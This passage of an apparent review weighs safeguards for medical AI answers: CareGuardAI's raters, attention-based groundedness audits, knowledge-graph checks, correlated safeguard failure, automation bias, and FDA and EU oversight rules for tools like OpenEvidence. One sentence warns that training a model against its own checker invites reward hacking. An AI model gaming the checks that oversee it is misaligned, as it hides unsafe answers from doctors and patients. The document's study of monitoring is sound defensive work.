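| 200 questions from MedHallu, a hallucination test | 60% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

These percentages come from CareGuardAI's own raters, so they mostly measure how often the system's answers pass its own checks. When Nasarian and colleagues tested the hallucination rater on answers known to be true or false, its area under the curve (AUROC) was 77%, meaning it would rate a false answer worse than a true one about 77% of the time. It was weakest on plausible errors. A rater this unreliable can't establish that 99.5% of answers are free of hallucination. A low block rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the answers are safe or that the raters pass unsafe ones.

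The danger rater also seems to penalise useful information. In the paper's opening example, a woman who is six months pregnant asks if she can take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini tells her to consult her doctor, explains that doctors sometimes recommend low doses to women at risk of pre-eclampsia, and warns against regular or high doses. The paper classes this answer as high-risk on the grounds that it prescribes medication. CareGuardAI's replacement says aspirin is sometimes used but can pose risks, and refers her to her obstetrician or midwife. The first answer does not seem dangerous, and the second tells her less. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system may refer too many low-risk questions to doctors.

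They then removed one component at a time, using the MedHallu questions.

| Version | Within both limits | Hallucination rating too high | Sent back for revision | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0% | 61.0% |
| No hallucination rater in the release decision | 58.0% | 42.0% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
| No danger rater in the release decision | 98.0% | 0.5% | 60.5% | 0.5% |
| Full system | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

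The second row is the best evidence for checking danger and hallucination separately. When the system used only the danger rating to block answers, it blocked 1% of them, although 42% had a hallucination rating above the limit.

But the table's rows are inconsistent. If 42% of answers exceed the hallucination limit when that rating isn't acted on, the full system should have to revise a similar share, yet it revised only 0.5%. The version without the danger rater revised 60.5%, even though it used the same controller and hallucination rater as the full system. Removing the danger rater should not make answers fail the hallucination check so much more often. The versions may have differed in some other way, so the table can't show how much each component contributes.

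The evidence for the controller is clearer. On the patient questions, its instructions alone cut safety violations from 19.7% to 2.8%. Instructions accounted for much of the improvement, as they did at the Mayo Clinic. Nasarian and colleagues did not test whether their checks would improve a model with medical safety training.

### Using attention to find unsupported sentences

A check can also use signals from inside the model. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, audited summaries of radiology reports and of conversations between doctors and patients. As a language model writes each token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much that token contributes to the next step. The researchers averaged these weights over all the model's layers. For output token *t*, they added up the weights on each source sentence and took the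 largest total:

cₜ = maxⱼ Σᵢ∈Sⱼ āₜ(i)

Here āₜ(i) is the average weight on source token *i*, and Sⱼ is the set of tokens in source sentence *j*. A summary sentence gets a groundedness score based on the cₜ values of its tokens. If attention is spread thinly over the source, the score is low and the sentence may be made up. The model computes the weights anyway, so the audit needs no retraining and no second model.

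For HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, the score had an AUROC of 0.77. The model wrote 3,000 sentences, of which 1,150 were not fully supported. Withholding the 20% of sentences with the lowest scores raised the share that were fully supported from 61.7% to 72.6%. These figures imply that about 490 of the 600 withheld sentences were not fully supported, so roughly four in five warnings were justified. About 660 sentences that were not fully supported remained in the summaries, where a doctor might trust them more because the audit had not flagged them.

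The audit worked poorly for Qwen3-8B, a general model, with an AUROC of 0.59. Yan and colleagues suggest that medical fine-tuning makes attention more informative, but HuatuoGPT was built on a different Qwen model, so its medical training may not explain the difference. A simpler check of each summary sentence's similarity to the closest source sentence did just as well for HuatuoGPT (0.76) and better for Qwen3 (0.70). Another language model supplied the labels for all these results, and the researchers inspected 100 of its judgments.

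Attention also can't show that a source is suitable. A model that copied a hyperkalaemia rate from a study of trimethoprim alone might attend strongly to the sentence that reports the rate, even though it was the wrong study to use. The entity checker described earlier is designed to catch that error.

### A full check for doubtful answers only

Abdullah and colleagues propose a way to check their graph-trained model's answers with less computation. A small program would predict each answer's safety score in under 5 milliseconds. Answers with a low predicted score would go to a full check against the knowledge graph or to a rule engine, and the model would rewrite them if necessary. About 91% of the model's answers meet the safety threshold, so most would not need the full check.

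Nobody has tested this setup. The rule engine improved a less safe model when it checked every answer, but here it would check only the answers that the small program selected. An unsafe answer that the program did not select would go straight to the doctor.

The proposal would also need an independent test. The graph-based scorer already decides which answers count as unsafe on the clinical safety score. If it also became the full check, it would flag every such answer by definition, and the measured safety of the answers it checked could reach 100% without any benefit to patients. A greater worry is that the scorer wrongly approves some answers because the graph lacks a drug interaction. Abdullah and colleagues note that new drug combinations may get falsely high scores for this reason. Training the small program on those scores would tend to make it approve the same answers.

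### How safeguards fail together

Suppose a model without safety training gives unsafe answers to 500 of 1,000 questions. A run-time check catches 400 of them, a miss rate of 20%. Safety training on its own also corrects 400 of the 500, leaving 100. If a hospital uses both, the number of unsafe answers that get through depends on whether the two safeguards fail on the same questions.

| Relation between the failures | Unsafe answers left by training | Of these, missed by the check | Unsafe answers released |
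|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 100 | 20 | 2% |
| Partly shared | 100 | 60 | 6% |
| Identical | 100 | 100 | 10% |

In general, the share of unsafe answers released is

P(unsafe after training) × P(check misses it | unsafe after training)

The second probability is the important one. A developer who tests the check on an untrained model's mistakes finds that it misses 20% of them (100 of 500) in every row of the table. To tell 2% from 10%, the developer has to test the check on the mistakes the model still makes after training.

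Automatic checks are likely to miss some of the mistakes that remain after training, because training removes the obvious ones and leaves those that are harder to spot. CareGuardAI's hallucination rater was least reliable on plausible mistakes.

A shared source can make the overlap much worse. Suppose a hospital's training examples, corpus and checker all rely on an old guideline that recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole without mentioning potassium. The model learns to recommend the drug, the search finds the passage that supports it, and the checker confirms that the answer matches the passage. All three safeguards fail together because the guideline is wrong for this patient. The Mayo Clinic's test used the same source as the system it tested, so it could not have revealed a mistake in that source.

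*MedFabric* (2026) tested programs that look for fabricated medical statements. They were right 68% to 91% of the time with good evidence, 57% to 60% without any, and did worse than chance with the wrong evidence. A checker given the same bad passage as the model may therefore be less accurate than one given no evidence. The paper also found that detection improved when the system left cases with low retrieval confidence to human reviewers.

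When a prompt omits patient data, a checker that reads only that prompt lacks the same information as the model and can miss the resulting errors. Adding more such checkers would not help, but linking the system to the patient's medication list might.

A hospital can reduce the overlap by giving the checker a different source, such as drug labels when the model answers from guidelines, and by giving it direct access to the patient's record. It should also avoid training a model against the checker that will later check its answers, because that would encourage reward hacking.

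### Delay, false alarms and upkeep

CareGuardAI took 13.8 seconds per question on average. A patient at home might not mind, but a doctor with four minutes per patient would spend almost 6% of the appointment waiting on a single question.

False alarms accumulate as a hospital adds checks. In the illustration, training leaves 900 safe answers, and a check that wrongly flags 5% of them raises 45 false alarms. If failures are unrelated, the check also catches 80 unsafe answers, so more than a third of its warnings would be wrong. A second check with the same false alarm rate would bring the total to about 88 false alarms if the two made unrelated mistakes. Checks with unrelated failures catch more unsafe answers together, but they also add more to the workload because they raise different false alarms.

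Every safeguard also needs maintenance. Training the Essen embedding model took about eight days on one graphics processor, and a hospital that replaces its embedding model must compute new embeddings for every passage. For the knowledge graph, Abdullah and colleagues suggest adding urgent drug warnings as small updates and rebuilding the whole graph every three to six months. They estimate that an update would take 15% to 20% of the computing time of fully retraining the scorer, but haven't tested this.

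The updates must also happen together. If a hospital puts a new dose in its corpus but leaves the old limit in its rule engine, the model will find the right dose and the check will block it.

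## What clinicians and regulators can verify

After a hospital updates a dose in its corpus or retrains its model, someone has to check whether the answers are safe. With safety training, that person can look at test results for the model as a whole. Retrieval lets them see the sources for each answer, and people can read and correct the documents in the corpus.

### Evidence about a model and evidence about an answer

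Suppose a hospital puts 1,000 test questions to a safety-trained model and its reviewers find no unsafe answers. If the true share of unsafe answers is *p*, the chance of getting 1,000 safe ones in a row is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This is about 5% when *p* is 0.003, so the hospital can be roughly 95% confident that fewer than 3 answers in 1,000 are unsafe. That is useful to someone deciding whether to buy the model, but a doctor reading one answer learns only that it is probably safe.

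The limit also applies only if the test questions resemble the ones doctors ask. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports results for Darwin, a new model from OpenEvidence, whose tool invented no references in Lotan and colleagues' test. Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly on MedQA, which imitates the American medical licensing exam. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, or about two and six wrong answers. The exam can barely distinguish such models any more. Exam questions also tend to include the relevant facts, whereas the doctor who asked about a bladder infection left out the potassium result. OpenEvidence cautions that these benchmarks test a model without a doctor using its answers.

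Testing the whole model can reveal errors that citations don't. If the hospital's test included 100 patients with raised potassium, reviewers would learn how often the model omits the warning about trimethoprim. The hospital can also count missed emergencies and needless refusals, for which there may be no source to cite.

A retrieval system needs the same kind of test, because a hospital can't work out its error rate from a list of sources. The hospital can also search the corpus to find some mistakes before they affect a patient. For example, a pharmacist can find every document that recommends trimethoprim and check which ones mention potassium.

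### What American clinicians ask

*JAMA* published the first large study of OpenEvidence in use on 15 October 2026. In *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, Vishal Patel and colleagues analysed 271 million questions that 952,008 American clinicians asked between January 2024 and June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that three of the authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data but did not fund the study. The JAMA Network also licenses content to the platform (Jeannot, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). These ties would be more troubling in a study of accuracy, but this study measured how clinicians used the tool, not whether its answers were right or what happened to patients.

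In June 2026 the tool had 703,265 active users, who asked an average of 39.5 questions each, or about 28 million in total. Even a perfect score on the hospital's test could not quite rule out an error rate of 3 in 1,000, which at that volume would mean about 83,000 unsafe answers a month.

Physicians asked about treatment and management (33.1%) far more often than diagnosis (13.9%) in a sample of 38.8 million questions described in Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). The treatment questions included choosing drugs, adjusting doses and checking safety. Jeannot points out that most published evaluations test diagnosis or exam questions, so there is the least evidence about whole models in the area where doctors use them most.

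Many questions also fell outside the asker's own specialty, from 35% for cancer and blood specialists to 88% for emergency physicians. The 88% figure probably exaggerates how unfamiliar the subjects were, since emergency physicians treat patients with every kind of illness. But about 70% of surgeons' questions were on non-surgical topics, too. Doctors mostly searched for studies and guidelines within their specialty, and for information about diseases and medicines outside it. A surgeon asking about an antibiotic is less likely than a kidney specialist to notice that an answer should have mentioned potassium.

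Clinicians with under ten years in practice asked the tool 43.4 questions a month, compared with 29.9 for those with 20 years or more. Less experienced clinicians may gain the most from quick access to research, but they have also had less time to learn to spot wrong answers.

### Whether sources help doctors catch errors

Some doctors say they check the sources. "I usually click through to the referenced papers," an emergency physician told NBC News, as quoted in Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*. This is weak evidence of what most doctors do, since those who rarely check may not tell a journalist. The *JAMA* study doesn't settle how often doctors check, because the number of questions a doctor asks doesn't indicate how many sources she opens.

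The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, distinguishes two forms of it, following incorrect advice and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The doctor treating the woman with raised potassium could make both mistakes by prescribing the antibiotic that the model recommended and not checking her potassium level, which its output left out.

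In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in patient cases with chest X-rays. Some cases came with an AI model's predictions, and some of those also included an explanation that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. The researchers deliberately included biased models that gave misleading predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

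| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped a little or not at all. Most of the harm remained even though the clinicians could see what the model had relied on.

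Training doctors to use AI doesn't stop its errors from misleading them either, judging from a small randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI, six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given correct advice. No group worked unaided, so the gap could reflect harm from bad advice, benefit from good advice, or both, but the trial shows that trained doctors often failed to correct the errors.

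Neither experiment tested citations to medical literature. A citation could work better than a highlighted X-ray, because a doctor can read a drug label and compare it with the answer, whereas a patch of colour gives her little to check. It could also work worse, if references from respected journals reassure her so much that she doesn't check the answer. A trial could test this by giving doctors the same answers, some of them wrong, with and without citations, and recording which sources they open and which errors they catch.

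Citations could lead doctors to check more answers but catch fewer errors. As an invented example, suppose that without citations, doctors look up 40 of 100 unsafe answers in a separate drug reference and catch 36 of them. With citations, they open the cited source for 60 of the 100. If they can detect only half of those errors from the cited source, they catch 30. This is a realistic danger when an answer is unsafe because it omits a warning, since the source that contains the warning is not among those cited.

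### The American test of independent review

In the United States, software intended to help diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which FDA regulates and may have to clear before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from that category, as FDA explains. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as the trace of a heart monitor.
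2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition is about what the developer intends the software to make possible. The law does not require proof that doctors actually review anything, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests.

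Developers have long found this condition hard to meet. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the disclosures FDA seemed to demand in 2022 virtually impossible. FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways.

The FDA now recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and the data they used. Each output should also include relevant facts about the patient and note anything missing or unexpected. Sources such as guidelines should carry a date or version. The FDA wants the most important information first, so that the detail doesn't overwhelm the doctor.

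### Whether citations alone would be enough

Two of FDA's examples suggest that they would not. In the first, a program ranks depression treatments by searching a database of clinical studies and matching them to the patient's diagnosis and demographics. It fails the fourth condition because the doctor can't read the full study reports, and because the program doesn't identify the studies that best match her patient or other considerations such as the warnings on the drug labels. A similar program for cancer drugs passes because it supplies all of this, along with a summary of each study's strength.

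The reply about the bladder infection has the same main shortcoming as the depression program. It cites a guideline the doctor can open, but it doesn't connect the recommendation with her patient's potassium or ACE inhibitor, or include the label's warning. A developer could argue that the tool only provides general reference information, which FDA treats more leniently. That argument is weaker when the tool reads the patient's record and recommends a drug for that patient.

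Adding the missing warning need not turn the tool into a device. FDA's examples of software that can stay outside device regulation include drug-interaction alerts and a program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. A similar alert for high potassium and trimethoprim would seem to fit the same category if it met all four conditions.

The fourth condition would be harder to meet with safety training alone. FDA also gives the example of an algorithm, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests what to do after a mammogram. FDA counts it as a device because the doctor can't learn which information it used, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables shaped the recommendation. The developer of a safety-trained language model could publish the first two but would struggle to provide the third, since the answer comes from billions of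 weights. Retrieval at least gives the doctor a basis to read, although van Dort and Heuss's experiment suggests that the model may have used a different one.

FDA also considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA does not define "time-critical". According to TechTarget, OpenEvidence's new default model answers in under five seconds. Reading the sources takes far longer, and a doctor who needs an answer that quickly may not have time to read them. The developer can state that the tool isn't for emergencies, but a doctor on an emergency ward may still use it for one.

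Software that meets all four conditions is exempt from FDA's review of medical devices, partly because the doctor can check each answer. If she doesn't check an answer, neither she nor FDA has examined it.

### Human oversight in the European Union

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. This category includes most software that informs decisions about treatment.

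None of these high-risk duties apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, which The National Law Review published in July 2026, reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the act lists, including emergency patient triage, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

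OpenEvidence left the EU and the United Kingdom in 2026 and cited the AI Act as the reason, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026). The act is not British law, and its main duties for medical AI were still more than a year away, so the company may have left in anticipation of them, or may also have had other reasons.

Citations would help a European hospital meet part of Article 14 by making answers easier to interpret. They don't give anyone the means to stop the system, or the time and authority to overrule it. A hospital could meet those requirements with a safety-trained model that has no retrieval, provided its staff understood the model's limits and could switch it off. But the staff would have less information when deciding whether to disregard a particular answer.

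### Changing a model and changing a corpus

Oversight also includes correcting the problems reviewers find. Editing the retrieval corpus can change only the passages included in the prompt, whereas retraining changes the model's weights, which can affect every answer.

A corpus edit is much easier to test than retraining. Suppose a hospital has logged 10,000 questions from the past month and replaces its guideline on urinary infections. It can repeat the searches without generating any answers, and might find that the retrieved passages have changed for 150 questions. Reviewers can then compare the old and new answers to those 150. For the other 9,850, the model receives exactly the same prompt as before, so the probabilities of its possible answers are also the same. Retraining could change the answers to all 10,000, so the hospital would have to rely on checking a sample and a fixed set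 of dangerous cases.

The shortcut covers only questions that resemble the logged ones. It also doesn't work if the hospital replaces its embedding model, because that can change the passages for nearly every question. The edit may fail even where the passages change, for example if the model keeps recommending trimethoprim from memory. Reviewers will see this only if they read the 150 answers.

| Task | Retrained model | Edited corpus |
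|---|---|---|
| Describe the change | List the new training examples; the new weights mean nothing to a reader | List the documents added, altered or removed |
| Test it | Repeat the safety tests for all behaviour | Review answers whose passages changed, then a sample of the rest |
| Keep a record | Model version and prompt for each answer | The same, plus corpus version, search settings and passages |
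| Undo it | Restore the old weights, which also removes every improvement from that round | Restore the old document and its embeddings |

Retrieval records matter most after a mistake. If a forged or outdated label has been in the corpus for a week, the hospital can look up every answer whose prompt included it and contact the doctors who asked. The hospital has no such record for a mistaken training example, which may have slightly influenced thousands of answers that nobody can easily identify.

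For software that does count as a medical device, the developer can send FDA a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and what risks they carry. If FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application each time. A plan might allow retraining on new drug interactions every three months if the model passes a fixed test of missed warnings and over-refusal. It could treat corpus updates the same way, with limits on which publishers' documents the developer may add. A change outside the plan, such as a switch to a different language model, could need a new application.

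A hospital whose doctors use an outside service controls much less of this. When OpenEvidence changes its default model, earlier tests of the service describe a model that doctors no longer use by default. The hospital may not have chosen the service, either. Avvenire reports that NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, formally integrated OpenEvidence only after its clinicians had started using it on their own. Before a formal integration, a hospital probably has no record of what its doctors asked or what the service answered.

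### Who does the checking

In a press release of 20 July, OpenEvidence (2026) argues that citations rightly give oversight to doctors, who can all see the evidence, whereas they have to take on trust answer-checking by reviewers "behind closed doors". The company supports this with a randomised study of 101 American physicians by a Stanford and Harvard research network. Physicians in one group, who could use any resource they liked, chose OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots combined for 19.8%. The tool was popular with doctors who had a choice, but they may have chosen it for its speed, and popularity is poor evidence that they check its sources or that its answers are right.

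A doctor doesn't need to read every citation if she checks the single claim she intends to act on in each answer. At two minutes per claim and the average user's 39.5 questions a month, this would take about 80 minutes a month, which seems manageable. The argument that citations give a busy doctor a task she cannot finish assumes she checks them all. OpenEvidence gave about 33 citations per prompt in Lotan and colleagues' test, so the average user would receive some 1,300 a month, and spending one minute on each would take almost 22 hours.

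The work of checking a citation is therefore a smaller problem than the risk that the cited source doesn't contain the warning the clinician needs. The editorial published with the *JAMA* study also cautions that a reference does not guarantee correct interpretation or relevance to the patient. For a question about treatment, spending two minutes on the drug's label may protect the patient better than spending them on the cited guideline.

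To make checking quicker, OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade in July, a feature that rates the quality of the research behind each answer (OpenEvidence, 2026). The company acknowledges that AI summaries tend to obscure differences between, for example, a large randomised trial and a small observational study. A visible rating could help a doctor who would otherwise treat both alike. It would not help in the bladder infection case, because the cited guideline would presumably get a good rating.

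Privacy rules can make it even harder for doctors to check an answer. MaineHealth, an American hospital system, advises its doctors not to enter protected health information into OpenEvidence, according to Mint. A cautious doctor may leave out medicines and test results that would have changed the answer, and she must compare the general advice with the patient's record herself. An approved system inside the hospital could avoid this by reading the record directly.

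The case for citations is stronger when someone other than the treating doctor checks them. A hospital pharmacist could review 200 randomly chosen treatment answers each month against their sources and the patients' records, with no patient waiting. If none were unsafe, the hospital could be about 95% confident that the rate of unsafe answers was below 1.5%. If the pharmacist found an unsafe answer, the log of retrieved passages would help the hospital work out whether the fault lay in the corpus, the search or the model. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that these tools lack independent evaluation and data on whether they improve patients' outcomes, and the reviews would supply some of this evidence. They would come too late to protect the patients in the sample, so the hospital would still need an automatic potassium alert when a doctor prescribes a drug.
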